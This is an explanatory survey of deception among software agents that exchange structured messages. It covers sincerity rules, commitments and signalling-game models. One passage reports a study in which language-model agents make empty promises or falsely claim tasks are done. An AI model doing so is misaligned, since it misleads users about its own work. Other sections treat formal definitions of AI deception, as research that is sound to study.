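# Deception in multi-agent systems that exchange structured messages

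## Structured messages and the ways they can mislead

A multi-agent system is a group of programs (agents) that each act on their own information and goals and coordinate by sending one another messages. One agent may look after a warehouse while another buys parts for a factory, and neither can inspect the other's internal workings. In many such systems the messages are structured, which means that the agent fills in separate parts, such as a type ("request" or "promise"), named fields with values, and perhaps some attached evidence, instead of writing a free sentence. Deception becomes a problem when the agents' goals differ and one can gain from another's false belief. Research on it takes its definitions from philosophy and its account of when lying is advantageous from game theory. More recent work adds experiments with language models, which now run many of the agents.

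Suppose a supplier's agent sends this to a buyer's agent:

```
type:      offer
quality:   high
in stock:  yes
evidence:  inspection record 4471
```

The supplier's agent is the sender, which composes the message. The buyer's agent is the receiver, which reads the message and acts on it, here by ordering or not ordering. Each line is a component, which can be true, false or missing independently of the others. A language of such messages is compositional if the meaning of a whole message follows from its parts and how they combine. A buyer who knows what "quality: high" and "in stock: no" mean can then understand a message that pairs them, even if nobody has sent that pair before.

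A message's type matters as much as its fields. Chopra and Singh (2012), in *Agent Communication*, put "I inform that", "I request that" and "I promise that" in front of the proposition "the door is open", which gives three different acts with the same content. If the type of the supplier's message changed from "offer" to "enquiry", the same fields would describe what somebody wants to buy.

### Six ways to mislead

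The buyer can come away from this message with a false picture in at least six ways.

- A false component: the goods are second grade, and the supplier writes "quality: high" anyway.
- A missing component: the supplier leaves out the delivery time, which it knows to be ten weeks.
- True components arranged to suggest a falsehood: the supplier makes a high-quality version, which has sold out, and a poor one, which is in stock. Each field is true of something, and the buyer concludes that the good version is available.
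- A promise the sender does not mean to keep: the supplier adds "delivery: Friday" with no intention of sending anything on Friday.
- A false source or false evidence: record 4471 covers a different batch, or no inspector ever wrote it.
- Alteration by an intermediary: the supplier wrote "in stock: no", and a broker who passed the message along changed it to "yes".

This is a working list, not a standard classification. It sorts cases mostly by where in the message the fault lies, but others sort them differently. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026) uses three categories from psychology: falsification, concealment and equivocation. Equivocation means making vague or hedged statements that the speaker can later deny. In this list, falsification corresponds to a false component and concealment to a missing one. Equivocation is harder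 in a message with fixed values, but it is still possible when a value is as vague as "high".

An older list, by the philosophers Chisholm and Feehan, sorts deception by its effect on the victim's beliefs. In the version quoted in *Deception Analysis with Artificial Intelligence* (Sarkadi, 2024), a deceiver may cause someone to acquire or keep a false belief, or to lose or fail to acquire a true one, or may merely allow any of these to happen. Sarkadi also cites the communication researcher Levine's objection that an inventory of forms is useful but does not define deception. The same is true of the six ways above. Sorting them by location is still useful in practice because the remedies differ. A digital signature would expose the broker's edit but not the second-grade goods, which somebody has to inspect.

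### Error, lie, bullshit and deception

A false field can be a lie or an error. If "in stock: yes" is false because the supplier's stock database is a day old, the supplier has made an error but has not lied. *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (Icard, Bourgne and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two by whether the speaker believes the content and whether the content is true.

| | Content is true | Content is false |
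|---|---|---|
| Speaker believes it | objective truth | erroneous truth (an error) |
| Speaker does not believe it | erroneous lie | objective lie |

The odd case is the erroneous lie, in which the sender says something it believes is false but is actually true. Icard and colleagues illustrate it with Sartre's story *The Wall*. A prisoner under interrogation says his comrade is hiding in a cemetery, believing he is somewhere else, but the comrade is there and the soldiers find him. Similarly, the supplier might write "in stock: yes" while believing the shelf is empty, unaware that a lorry restocked it an hour ago. The buyer ends up with a true belief even though the supplier lied. A sender can therefore lie without misleading anyone, and can also mislead through an honest error.

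Bullshit, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, is indifference to truth. In *Truth, Lies and Bullshit*, Caminada writes that a liar knows the statement is false, whereas a bullshitter has no proper knowledge to support it either way. A supplier's agent is bullshitting if it writes "in stock: yes" because such offers sell, without ever querying the warehouse. The two-by-two table has no separate place for this. An agent with no view on the stock does not believe what it asserts, so it falls in the bottom row with the liars. The distinction matters for software because a program that must fill every field can produce bullshit without any plan to deceive.

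In *Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems*, Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues (2019) distinguish deception from both lying and bullshit. They define it as one agent's intention to make another believe something that the first agent believes is false, in order to achieve an ulterior goal. Under this definition, the deceiver's words need not be false, and an attempt counts even if it fails.

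In Sarkadi and colleagues' model, the deceiver, Donald, wants the questioner, Ivan, to believe φ, which Donald thinks is false. Donald knows that Ivan would infer φ from ψ, so he simulates what Ivan would conclude from each possible answer and chooses ψ. In the worked example Donald also thinks ψ is false, so he deceives Ivan by lying. But Sarkadi and colleagues point out that if Donald believed ψ, he would deceive Ivan by telling the truth. For example, ψ could be "this batch passed inspection" and φ could be "this batch is undamaged". If the warehouse flooded after the inspection, the supplier can deceive the buyer by citing a genuine record. Herzig (2014) and co-authors use a formal logic of belief and intention to define half-truths and withheld information separately from lies and bullshit.

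In this model, a truthful answer can also mislead. Donald estimates its chance of deceiving Ivan by multiplying Ivan's trust (0.4 in the example), its own communicative skill (0.8) and its confidence in its beliefs about Ivan's mind (0.8), which gives about 0.26. A "cautious" Donald attempts deception only when the estimate is at least 0.75, so it answers truthfully. But Ivan is "sceptical" and accepts an answer only when its trust is at least 0.75. Since its trust is only 0.4, it takes the true answer for a lie, believes the opposite, and reasons from that to the false conclusion Donald had wanted.

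Sarkadi and colleagues call this "unintended deception", but the label fits poorly with their own definition, since Donald had stopped trying to deceive. "A true message that misled" is a better description. The numbers are stipulated, and the result depends on Ivan believing the opposite of whatever it distrusts. If Ivan had ignored the answer instead, it would have stayed ignorant but avoided the false conclusion.

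All these distinctions except truth and falsity depend on what the sender believes or intends, which is a problem when the sender is someone else's program. Game theorists avoid this problem with formal tests that identify deceptive signals from payoffs and the receiver's beliefs. The people who designed the first general languages for software agents instead made sincerity part of what a message means.

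### The sincerity rule in KQML and FIPA-ACL

KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language, came out of an American defence-funded effort to let separately built databases and reasoning programs share knowledge. In *A semantics approach for KQML*, Labrou and Finin give a sample "tell" message from a program named Gen-1 to another named Gen-DB, with the content "father(John,Alice)". Other fields identify the language of the content, the vocabulary it uses, and the earlier question the message answers.

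The split between a message's type and its content comes from speech act theory, which treats speaking as a way of acting. *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* (2025) gives an example from football, where a referee's call of "foul" makes it a foul but a player's shout of the same word doesn't change the game.

A KQML "tell" means that the sender states that it believes the content. Labrou and Finin then leave sincerity alone, because they assume that all agents are "sincere to the best of their ability". In *Towards a standard for an Agent Communication Language* they write out the condition that agent A must meet before telling B that X:

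Bel(A, X) ∧ Know(A, Want(B, Know(B, S)))

Here S stands for B believing X or B not believing X. In words, A believes X and knows that B wants to settle its own view of X. Taken strictly, this forbids unsolicited information, for which Labrou and Finin suggest a separate "proactive-tell". Once the message has gone through, B knows that A believes X, but must still work out whether X is true.

FIPA, the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, was an association of companies and universities that wrote a successor standard, FIPA-ACL, with 22 message types. One of its sample messages is close to the supplier's market: an agent invites another to propose a price for fifty boxes of plums. The basic type for stating facts is "inform". Under the rules in FIPA (2002), agent i may inform agent j of φ only if

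B<sub>i</sub> φ ∧ ¬B<sub>i</sub>(Bif<sub>j</sub> φ ∨ Uif<sub>j</sub> φ)

That is, the sender i believes φ and does not believe that the receiver j already has a view on φ, firm or uncertain. The intended effect is that j comes to believe φ. FIPA does not guarantee this effect, which depends on how much j trusts i's sincerity and reliability. According to a footnote, an agent might have reason to be insincere, for instance to protect confidential information, but such cases are outside the standard's scope.

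The rule applies to more than statements of fact, because FIPA defines many other message types in terms of "inform". An agent that sends an "agree" message informs the requester that it intends to carry out the request, so an agent that agrees insincerely is sending a false "inform" about its own intentions.

FIPA also has a message type, "propagate", for passing messages along a chain. Each forwarding agent must replace the sender's name with its own, so the next receiver reads the content as the forwarder's statement. The message has the same form whether or not the forwarder has edited the content.

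### From private beliefs to public commitments

Icard and colleagues state the standard objection to FIPA's rule. Under the rule, a well-formed assertion is sincere by construction, but the rule constrains private mental states, which no outsider can verify. If the supplier sends an "inform" that it does not believe, it misuses the message type, but the buyer receives the same characters as in a sincere message and cannot prove the misuse.

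Labrou and Finin pointed out that a designer could claim to comply with their rivals' more elaborate logics, but there was "no way to test the actual code's conformance". In their own simpler version, "Bel" means only that the content is true or provable in the agent's knowledge base, and describing the program as having beliefs is a way of viewing it. This definition helps the supplier's programmer, who can inspect the knowledge base, but not the buyer.

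KQML's motivating example was a single company whose calendars, staff database and room bookings would exchange messages to schedule meetings. Assuming sincerity carries little risk there because nobody gains by lying. The assumption is riskier in a market, where agents have competing owners who may gain by deceiving each other.

The answer that many researchers adopted was to define messages by what they publicly commit the sender to. *The Civilization Framework* (2026) credits this move to the computer scientist Munindar Singh, and *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* contrasts the two approaches as "mentalist" and "social". Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, give a commitment the form

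c = ⟨x, y, φ, α, ρ, δ⟩

where debtor x owes creditor y the action α once condition φ holds, within the time window δ, unless ρ releases the debtor. The supplier (x) owes the buyer (y) delivery of 200 units (α) once payment arrives (φ), within five days (δ), unless the buyer cancels (ρ). Anyone who can see the messages, the payment and the loading dock can work out whether the supplier kept the commitment. What the supplier believed when it wrote the message drops out of the question. Assertions can go the same way: by writing "quality: high" the supplier becomes answerable for the quality.

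Chopra and Singh go further and would drop the fixed list of message types. They argue that a single broad meaning for "inform" rarely suits a particular application, and that developers end up adding meanings they never document. They would have each application define its own types and the commitments each one creates. In a market, for example, the market's rules would determine what "offer" means. The idea has returned with language-model agents, and *The Civilization Framework* lists several recent systems that attach commitments to their messages.

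A drawback of commitments is that buyers usually catch the supplier late. On the sixth day, the record shows that the goods did not arrive, but not whether the supplier ever meant to send them, because an insincere promise and a broken-down lorry leave the same entry. Many buyers will not care about the difference, but anyone who wants to identify deception in the sense of Sarkadi and colleagues still has to tell the two apart.

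Observers can detect some bad promises immediately. Tang and colleagues study "empty commitments", promises that nothing in the agent's tools or runtime could carry out, such as "I will remind you tomorrow" from a chatbot that runs only when the user writes. Checking for one requires only the agent's configuration and a single reply, so observers don't need to wait or infer the agent's intentions.

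The researchers gave language models 293 requests that invite empty promises. In one setup, where the models had no tools and no description of their own runtime, four open-weight models of 8 to 14 billion parameters made an empty promise or falsely reported the job as done in 45.9% of replies. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model, did so in 4.4%, although it also graded the replies, including its own. These rates do not estimate how often users encounter the problem, because the researchers chose the requests to tempt the models, wrote more than half of them from templates, and found almost none in real chat logs.

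Telling the open-weight models the facts about their runtime nearly halved failures when the agent had no way to carry out the request. When the agent had a scheduler, the same information made no difference, and the models kept promising reminders without setting them.

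## Signalling games: when misleading the receiver pays

A supplier's agent may gain by labelling second-grade goods "quality: high", depending on how the buyer's agent responds to the label. That response depends in turn on how often suppliers use the label falsely. Game theorists study this mutual dependence with signalling games, in which a sender has some information and sends a message, and a receiver acts on the message alone. Setting up such a game requires only a list of possible states, the probability of each, and each player's payoff from each act in each state.

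### Games with a common interest

The philosopher David Lewis described the simplest version in 1969, to explain how signals could acquire meanings by convention. Take three equally likely states, three messages and three acts, with one right act for each state. Both players earn 1 if the receiver picks the right act and 0 if it doesn't. A pair of strategies is an equilibrium if neither player could do better by changing only its own. This game has equilibria of three kinds:

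- Perfect signalling: the sender uses a different message for each state, and the receiver is always right.
- Partial pooling: the sender uses one message for states 1 and 2 and keeps the other two messages for state 3. The receiver is right two times in three.
- Babbling: the messages have no connection with the states, so the receiver ignores them and is right one time in three.

Any message can stand for any state, as long as both players follow the same convention. A common interest does not guarantee perfect signalling. Martínez, in *Deception as Cooperation*, cites simulations of this three-state game in which strategies spread according to their payoffs. Just under 5% of the runs never reached perfect signalling, although nobody had any reason to mislead.

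Economists call messages cheap talk if they cost nothing, bind nobody and cannot be checked. Sobel (2007) points out in *Signaling Games* that babbling is always an equilibrium of a cheap-talk game. It is the only possible outcome when every sender wants the same act from the receiver whatever the state. If workers could show their skill only through cheap talk, they would all claim to be skilled, and employers would pay them all the same wage. Likewise, if every supplier wants an order whatever the quality of its goods, the buyer learns nothing from the message "high".

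### A sender with a small bias

In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Crawford and Sobel analysed communication between a sender and a receiver whose interests partly agree. Suppose the supplier's agent knows how much of a part the buyer will need next month, as a fraction t of a full lorryload, and every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The buyer orders an amount a and loses (a − t)². The supplier also wants the order to follow the need, but prefers it larger by a small amount b, its bias, and loses (a − t − b)².

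Suppose the true figure is t, and the supplier wants the buyer to believe it is t + b. If the buyer took every figure at face value, the supplier would report t + b. A buyer who knew this would subtract b, and the supplier would then add 2b. The supplier therefore cannot communicate exact figures in equilibrium. Crawford and Sobel showed that the sender in effect reports only which of several intervals t lies in.

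*Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026) gives the algebra for this uniform case. A buyer who learns only that t lies in some interval orders the midpoint. A supplier whose t falls exactly on the boundary between two intervals must be indifferent between the two messages. Its preferred order, b above the boundary, must then lie halfway between the two midpoints. Rearranging this condition makes each interval 4b longer than the one below it. Since N intervals have to add up to 1, the lowest has length

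1/N − 2b(N − 1)

which is positive only if 2N(N − 1)b < 1. The largest N that satisfies this is the greatest number of messages the buyer can usefully tell apart.

If b = 0.12, the left-hand side is 0.48 for N = 2 and 1.44 for N = 3, so there are at most two messages. The lower interval has length 0.5 − 0.24 = 0.26. The supplier in effect reports "below 0.26" or "above 0.26", and the buyer orders 0.13 or 0.63. A supplier at the boundary would like an order of 0.38, exactly halfway between the two. A field with room for four decimal places would not help, because the buyer could not believe the extra digits.

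A smaller bias allows more messages, with three possible when b is below 1/12 and four when it is below 1/24. As b rises towards 0.25, the lower interval shrinks to zero, and when b is 0.25 or more, the supplier cannot convey any information.

The supplier also loses by being free to exaggerate. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), which measures language models against this game, gives formulas for the average losses. At b = 0.12, the formulas give the following values.

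| | Buyer's loss | Supplier's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier reveals t exactly | 0 | 0.014 |
| Two messages | 0.035 | 0.050 |
| Babbling | 0.083 | 0.098 |

The supplier would do better on average, over all values of t, if it could not lie. It cannot get this benefit by promising honesty, because it always has a reason to misstate the figure once it has seen t.

The mathematics doesn't determine whether the two messages are lies. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) defines a lie as a message whose accepted meaning is false, however the receiver interprets it. When t is above 0.26, the supplier could write "between 0.26 and 1", which is true but vague. It could also write "0.95" every time, which would almost always be a lie, but a buyer who knew the habit would still order 0.63 and would not be deceived. *Cheap Talk* (Dean, 2017), a set of lecture slides on the same model, suggests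 that the sender could use the names of football teams as messages.

### When messages cost something

A supplier that offers a warranty pays more if its goods are bad. This is costly signalling, which works because the message costs less for senders with good news. Sobel's survey traces the idea to Michael Spence's model of education, in which able workers get more schooling because they find it easier. When suppliers signal this way, the buyer can infer quality exactly, but good suppliers have to spend money just to distinguish themselves from bad ones.

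When messages instead carry proof, so that suppliers can withhold test results but not forge them, the supplier with the best result publishes it. The next best then publishes too, to avoid being grouped with the rest, and so on down until the buyer takes silence to mean the worst result. This argument holds only if every supplier wants the buyer to think its goods are better and the buyer knows that the supplier has a result. Sobel notes that withholding can survive in equilibrium if the supplier might never have run the test.

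Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* penalises the sender for false messages, which allows for cases between cheap talk, where the penalty is zero, and proof, where it is infinite. In *Truth and Deception* (2026), the sender instead dislikes giving the receiver a belief that differs from the sender's own expectation. In the version that reduces to Crawford and Sobel's game, the sender still reports only intervals.

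### A definition without intentions

In *Signals* (2010), the philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed a test for deception that could apply to bacteria as well as people. A signal misleads if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of a false one. A misleading signal is deceptive if the sender sends it systematically and benefits at the receiver's expense. Skyrms measures benefit and expense against what each party would have got if the receiver had known the true state.

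Suppose a batch is high or low quality with probability 0.5 each. Of the suppliers, 80% report honestly and 20% always write "high". The buyer reads "high" in all the cases where quality is high, and in a fifth of the cases where it is low. After reading it, the probability of high quality is

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.833

If the batch is actually low quality, the message has misled the buyer by lowering the probability it assigns to the true state from 0.5 to 0.167. Suppose the buyer gains 1 from ordering a good batch and loses 3 from ordering a bad one. Without a message, it would not order. After "high", it expects to gain 0.833 − 0.5 = 0.333, so it orders. The supplier makes a sale it would have lost had the buyer known the truth, and the signal is deceptive by Skyrms's test.

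Lying works here because most suppliers are honest, which gives the buyer reason to trust the word "high". If a share x of suppliers always write "high" and the rest are honest, the probability of good quality after reading it is 1/(1 + x). The buyer orders only if this probability is at least 0.75, so once x passes one third, the buyer stops ordering and suppliers with good batches lose their sales too. Something outside the game, such as programming or a penalty, must also keep the 80% honest, because a supplier free to choose would write "high" for a bad batch as long as the word still brought in orders.

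### Half-truths and accuracy

Problems arise when there are more than two states. Skyrms illustrated deception with the game below. The states are equally likely, and each cell gives the sender's payoff, then the receiver's.

| | Act 1 | Act 2 | Act 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| State 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| State 3 | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

The sender uses one message in states 1 and 2 and another in state 3. When the receiver gets the shared message, it picks act 3, which guarantees it 8, over a gamble with an expected payoff of 5. If the true state is 2, the message has raised the receiver's probability for state 1, which is false, from 1/3 to 1/2. The sender gets 10 and the receiver gets 8. If the receiver had known the state, the sender would have got 2 and the receiver 10. Skyrms therefore calls the message deceptive.

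But the message also raised the probability of the true state from 1/3 to 1/2. Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, compare this to a shell game in which a performer hides a ball under one of three cups. You turn one over, and it is empty. Each remaining cup, including the wrong one, is now more likely to hide the ball, although all you have done is learn that one cup is empty. Under Skyrms's test, a shift from one set of probabilities to another can also be misleading, and so can the shift straight back. Fallis and Lewis conclude that the sender in this game withholds information without misleading anyone.

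In their view, a signal misleads if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate overall. One common measure, the Brier score, adds up the squared differences between each probability and the truth (1 for the true state and 0 for the others), so a lower score means greater accuracy. In Skyrms's game, the shared message improves the score from 0.67 to 0.50. The false "high" in the supplier example worsens it from 0.50 to 1.39.

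Their proposal is still incomplete as a definition, because philosophers disagree about the right measure. Suppose the receiver's probabilities for three states move from (0.4, 0.6, 0) to (0.38, 0.31, 0.31) and the first state is true. The Brier score improves because the probability on the wrong states is no longer concentrated on one of them. The score under the main rival, the logarithmic rule, gets worse because it depends only on the probability of the true state, which has fallen.

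Fallis and Lewis also reject Skyrms's measure of benefit. In one of their games, a misleading message earns the sender 4, against 0 if the receiver had known the truth, so it passes Skyrms's test. But an uninformative message would have earned 12, so the sender may have made a mistake. They want some reason to think the sender doesn't mislead by accident, for instance that learning or selection would make the message more common. They drop the requirement that the receiver lose out, since people tell white lies for the listener's good.

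Sobel's definition compares a message with the other messages the sender could have sent, rather than with what the receiver believed beforehand. Saying nothing can therefore be deceptive if another available message would have brought the receiver closer to the truth. This covers the supplier who leaves out a ten-week delivery time, even if the buyer's beliefs become no less accurate and the omission would not count as deception under the accuracy test.

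### Can deception last?

Fallis and Lewis show that deception can persist even when receivers adjust to what senders do. In Skyrms's game, suppose the sender uses message A with probability 7/9 in state 1 and 2/9 in state 2, and message B with these probabilities reversed. When the sender uses A in state 2, the probability of the true state falls from 1/3 to 2/9. Even knowing the sender's strategy, the receiver does best with act 3, which has an expected payoff of 8, compared with 7.8 for act 1. The sender already gets 10 in every state, so neither player has a reason to change.

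This example proves that deception can pay, but it is a weak case. If the sender used a single message for states 1 and 2, the receiver would still choose act 3 and both players' payoffs would be unchanged. The sender gains from not distinguishing the two states, and making the receiver think the wrong state is more likely adds nothing to that gain.

Skyrms's example does count against a proposal by Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats a use of a signal as deceptive when receivers would respond differently if it were more common. The false "high" meets this condition, because buyers stop ordering once liars exceed one third. But in Skyrms's game, the receiver would still choose act 3 even if the sender used A every time in state 2.

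Deception can also be temporary. Fallis and Lewis describe a game in which a sender in state 2 earns 2 by sending its usual message and 5 by sending the message for state 1, so more state-2 senders switch to the state-1 message. That message misleads while only some of them use it. Once they all do, it just means "state 1 or state 2" and no longer misleads.

Females of the firefly genus *Photuris* imitate the mating flash of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that respond. By the same reasoning, Fallis and Lewis accept the awkward conclusion that the flash is not deceptive once males respond to the true mix of mates and predators, because it then makes both more likely in the same proportion. Yet *Animal deception and the content of signals*, by the same two philosophers, defends an account of what signals mean under which the mimicry does mislead the male. The second view has some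 merit for a market, because a buyer who has learned that "high" may mean anything has accurate probabilities but still cannot tell which supplier is cheating it.

Martínez objects to judging signals one at a time. He treats the sender's and receiver's strategies as a channel that turns states into acts, and asks how well the whole channel serves each of them. In Skyrms's game, the best average payoffs the two can reach range from 10 for the sender and 8.67 for the receiver to 4.67 for the sender and 10 for the receiver. Martínez constructs a channel exactly halfway between, which gives the sender 7.33 and the receiver 9.33. When the sender uses one of its messages in state 2, the message lowers the probability of the true state from 0.33 to 0.30 and benefits the sender. The message counts as deceptive by Skyrms's test and misleading by Fallis and Lewis's, although the channel as a whole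 is fair.

He objects only to the idea that whatever meets Skyrms's definition must be exploitation, not to the definition itself. He is right, but his halfway channel is not an equilibrium, so the sender would drift towards the channel it prefers unless something prevented it. A market operator could enforce the halfway channel, but two rival agents would not keep to it on their own.

### Putting intention back

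*Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Ward et al., 2023) defines deception for AI agents in causal games. A causal game is a diagram of which variables and decisions influence which others, together with each agent's payoffs. It can be used to work out what an agent would have done if something had been different. Under this definition, a sender deceives a target about a claim if the sender intentionally causes the target's decision, the target believes the claim, the claim is false, and the sender does not believe it.

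They define belief and intention through behaviour. An agent believes a claim if it acts as it would on observing that the claim is true, and would have acted differently on observing that it is false. An agent causes an outcome intentionally if some other action would have served it just as well had the outcome been guaranteed anyway. If the order had been guaranteed, writing "low" would have served the supplier just as well, so it wrote "high" to get the order. The buyer orders just as it would if it were sure of the quality. The supplier therefore deceives the buyer under both this definition and Skyrms's.

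Skyrms's test and Ward and colleagues' definition disagree about whether profitable errors are deceptive. Suppose a supplier's stock database is always a day out of date, and the supplier never repairs it because the mistakes bring in sales. The false message "in stock: yes" systematically misleads buyers and benefits the supplier, so it meets Skyrms's test. It isn't deception under Ward and colleagues' definition, because the agent that sends it believes it. Their definition suits a developer who can rerun an agent under altered conditions, but a buyer who sees only the messages and their results will find Skyrms's easier to apply.

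### A detector for false messages

A standard signalling game has no mechanism for detecting false messages. *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2018) adds a detector that sounds an alarm with probability β when the message is false (the true-positive rate) and α when it is true (the false-positive rate). The receiver sees the message and whether the alarm sounded, then guesses which of two states holds. The receiver wants to guess correctly, and the sender always wants it to guess wrong.

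The sender never reveals the state completely in equilibrium. If one state is likely enough beforehand, the receiver bets on it and ignores both message and alarm. In the middle range both players randomise, and the quality of the detector matters. When the receiver has equal stakes in the two states, Pawlick and colleagues' formulas for the share of true messages simplify to

β/(α + β) if α + β > 1

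(1 − β)/(2 − α − β) if α + β < 1

With a detector that raises alarms readily (α = 0.3, β = 0.9), 75% of messages are true. A more cautious detector (α = 0.1, β = 0.7) has the same gap between its two rates, but only 25% of messages are true because senders lie more when alarms are rare. Improving the cautious detector to α = 0.05 and β = 0.75 makes senders lie even more, and the share of true messages drops to 21%.

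However, the receiver can guess right more often even when the sender lies more. In equilibrium, the receiver is right 75% of the time with either the trigger-happy detector or the original cautious one. With the improved cautious detector, it is right 79% of the time, because it takes into account that most messages are false. Pawlick and colleagues' numerical runs suggest that, for a given gap, a receiver does best with a detector that misses lies as often as it raises false alarms. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.8, the receiver is right 80% of the time. The choice of detector therefore depends on whether the aim is to make senders more honest or to help receivers make better decisions.

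A better detector can even help the deceiver. Pawlick and colleagues apply the game to honeypots, decoy computers that a network's defender disguises as working ones to catch intruders. If one machine in ten is a decoy and the intruder's detector is poor, the intruder ignores the detector and attacks every machine, which does the defender great harm. If the detector is good, the intruder acts on its alarms and sometimes leaves working machines alone.

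Assuming that the sender always wants the receiver to be wrong describes that defender reasonably well, but it describes a supplier poorly, because a supplier with good products wants to be believed. The detector also reacts only to false messages, so a genuine inspection record that predates a flood would set off no more alarms than any other true statement, even though it could mislead the receiver.

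Crawford and Sobel's limits follow by proof from their assumptions, so renaming the fields or enlarging the vocabulary cannot remove them. But the games so far assume that the receiver knows the sender's bias, the share of liars, or the detector's error rates, and that it responds perfectly. If the buyer in the earlier example still thinks that 20% of suppliers always write "high" when the true figure has risen to 50%, it keeps ordering and loses an average of 0.33 per order. The games also treat a message as a single signal, whereas a buyer reading a structured offer may be able to trust one field and doubt another.

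## Messages made of parts: which lies a receiver can isolate

A buyer's agent can trust the stock field of an offer and doubt the quality field only if it knows what each field means by itself. An agent can handle structured messages well without this knowledge by learning a separate response to each complete message. This is a whole-message receiver. A part-by-part receiver learns what each component means and combines the meanings. The two can behave identically until one component becomes unreliable.

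### Learning a message whole

*Compositional understanding in signaling games* (Freeborn, 2025) compares such receivers in a small signalling game. A professor is wearing a red dress, a blue dress, a red suit or a blue suit. Two senders see the outfit, and each sends one of two signals. The receiver sees both signals and guesses the outfit. Everyone earns 1 if the guess is right and 0 otherwise. The game would be mathematically the same if a single sender filled in two fields.

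The signals mean nothing at first, and the players learn by drawing balls from urns. Each sender has an urn for each outfit, with one ball for each signal. The receiver has an urn for each pair of signals, with one ball for each outfit. In each round, every player draws a ball from the relevant urn and does what it indicates. Each player then returns its ball, and adds another of the same kind if the receiver guessed correctly. If the learning succeeds, one sender's signals come to mean "dress" and "suit", and the other's "red" and "blue".

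Now the colour sender switches from "red" to the French word "rouge", which the receiver has never seen. The receiver has no urn for "dress, rouge", so it creates one with a single ball for each outfit. It is as likely to guess a suit as a dress, although it has responded correctly to "dress" for thousands of rounds.

In *Information and Meaning in the Evolution of Compositional Signals*, LaCroix (2025) uses this kind of replacement to make precise Franke's concern that the parts of such signals need not mean anything to the receiver by themselves. LaCroix measures information in bits. Picking out one of four equally likely outfits takes 2 bits, and narrowing the four down to two takes 1.

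| Message after the switch | Whole-message receiver | Part-by-part receiver |
|---|---|---|
| dress, rouge | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| suit, rouge | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| dress, blue | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| suit, blue | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Average | 1 bit | 1.5 bits |

A receiver that understood the parts would lose half a bit on average. When Freeborn simulated the standard receiver and made the switch after 50,000 rounds, the receiver lost almost one bit.

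### Two receivers that learn the parts

Freeborn's "minimalist" receiver has an urn for each component (red, blue, dress and suit). When it correctly guesses "red dress", it adds a red-dress ball to both the red urn and the dress urn. In the long run, the dress urn is split evenly between red-dress and blue-dress balls, and the red urn between red-dress and red-suit balls. If the receiver pooled the two urns and drew a ball, it would choose the red dress only half the time, and the blue dress and the red suit a quarter of the time each.

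Freeborn therefore makes the receiver favour the leading option more strongly. The receiver chooses each outfit with a probability proportional to exp(x/T), where x is the outfit's share of the pooled draw and T is a "temperature" that favours the leader more as it falls. With T = 0.05, for example, the receiver chooses the red dress 98.7% of the time. In Freeborn's simulation, this kind of receiver lost almost half a bit after the switch, as a part-by-part receiver should.

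The "generalist" receiver keeps urns for the components and for their combinations. It responds to the full message, as the standard receiver does, and learns to communicate just as often. If it starts every combination containing the new word "rouge" from scratch, it loses almost a whole bit, like the standard receiver. If it instead assumes that "rouge" is statistically independent of everything it already knows, it loses only half a bit but takes longer to learn the word. So a receiver that stores information about the parts also needs a sensible rule for handling a part it doesn't understand.

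LaCroix argues that receivers can't learn to understand the parts of a message through a change to the learning rule alone, and that the game itself must be structured differently. He applies this argument to Franke's rule, under which a success also strengthens responses to similar messages. Freeborn thinks Franke's rule does work, although it needs a built-in measure of similarity. Freeborn's own receivers play the original game and keep the half bit. This refutes LaCroix only if the receiver's urns count as part of the learning rule rather than the game's structure, a distinction that makes little practical difference to someone building a buyer's agent.

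Components can also gain their own meanings by being useful separately. Barrett, Skyrms and Cochran (2018), in *Hierarchical Models for the Evolution of Compositional Language*, simulated a game about black or white cats and dogs in which the receiver sometimes needs only the colour, sometimes only the animal, and sometimes both. An "executive" sender learns which senders should signal, and an executive receiver learns how to interpret the signals. The players succeed only if they send nothing unnecessary. With one sender assigned to colour and the other to animals, about 97% of runs produced an efficient compositional language. When the senders had to learn their roles, about 74% of runs came close to perfect communication, and some of the others got stuck with signals that didn't separate colour from animal.

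### What follows for lying

Freeborn's players win and lose together, so the model does not include deception. The consequences for a dishonest supplier are deductions from the model and have not been tested in simulation here.

Suppose a supplier's agent reports stock truthfully but writes "quality: high" on everything. If the buyer's agent interprets messages part by part, it can reset its entries for the quality field once it detects this, and keep those for stock. With two equally likely values in each field, it keeps 1 bit of information out of 2. A buyer's agent that interprets only whole messages has no separate entries for stock. Every message it has learned contains a quality value, so if it resets all the messages with a suspect component, it loses everything it has learned.

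The difference grows with the number of fields and the number of values per field. With four fields of five values each, a part-by-part receiver tracks 4 × 5 = 20 field values, while a whole-message receiver tracks 5⁴ = 625 messages. The value "quality: high" occurs in 125 of those messages, and a whole-message receiver that catches the lie in one of them learns nothing about the other 124.

A whole-message receiver could recover some of this with a better rule. The basic receiver in Barrett and colleagues' game has one urn for each pair of signals, but when only one signal arrives, it picks at random between the two urns that match. A buyer could likewise ignore the quality field and consult every stored message with the same stock value.

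However, neither kind of receiver will necessarily discover the lie. Unlike "rouge", a lie is a message the buyer already has a response to. If half the goods are high quality, the buyer's usual response to "high, in stock" still succeeds half the time. Freeborn's urns gain balls after successes and lose none after failures, so the buyer keeps responding the same way. The buyer would also need a record of how often each field has been false, which it could build by inspecting the goods that arrive.

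### Qualifiers attached to the wrong thing

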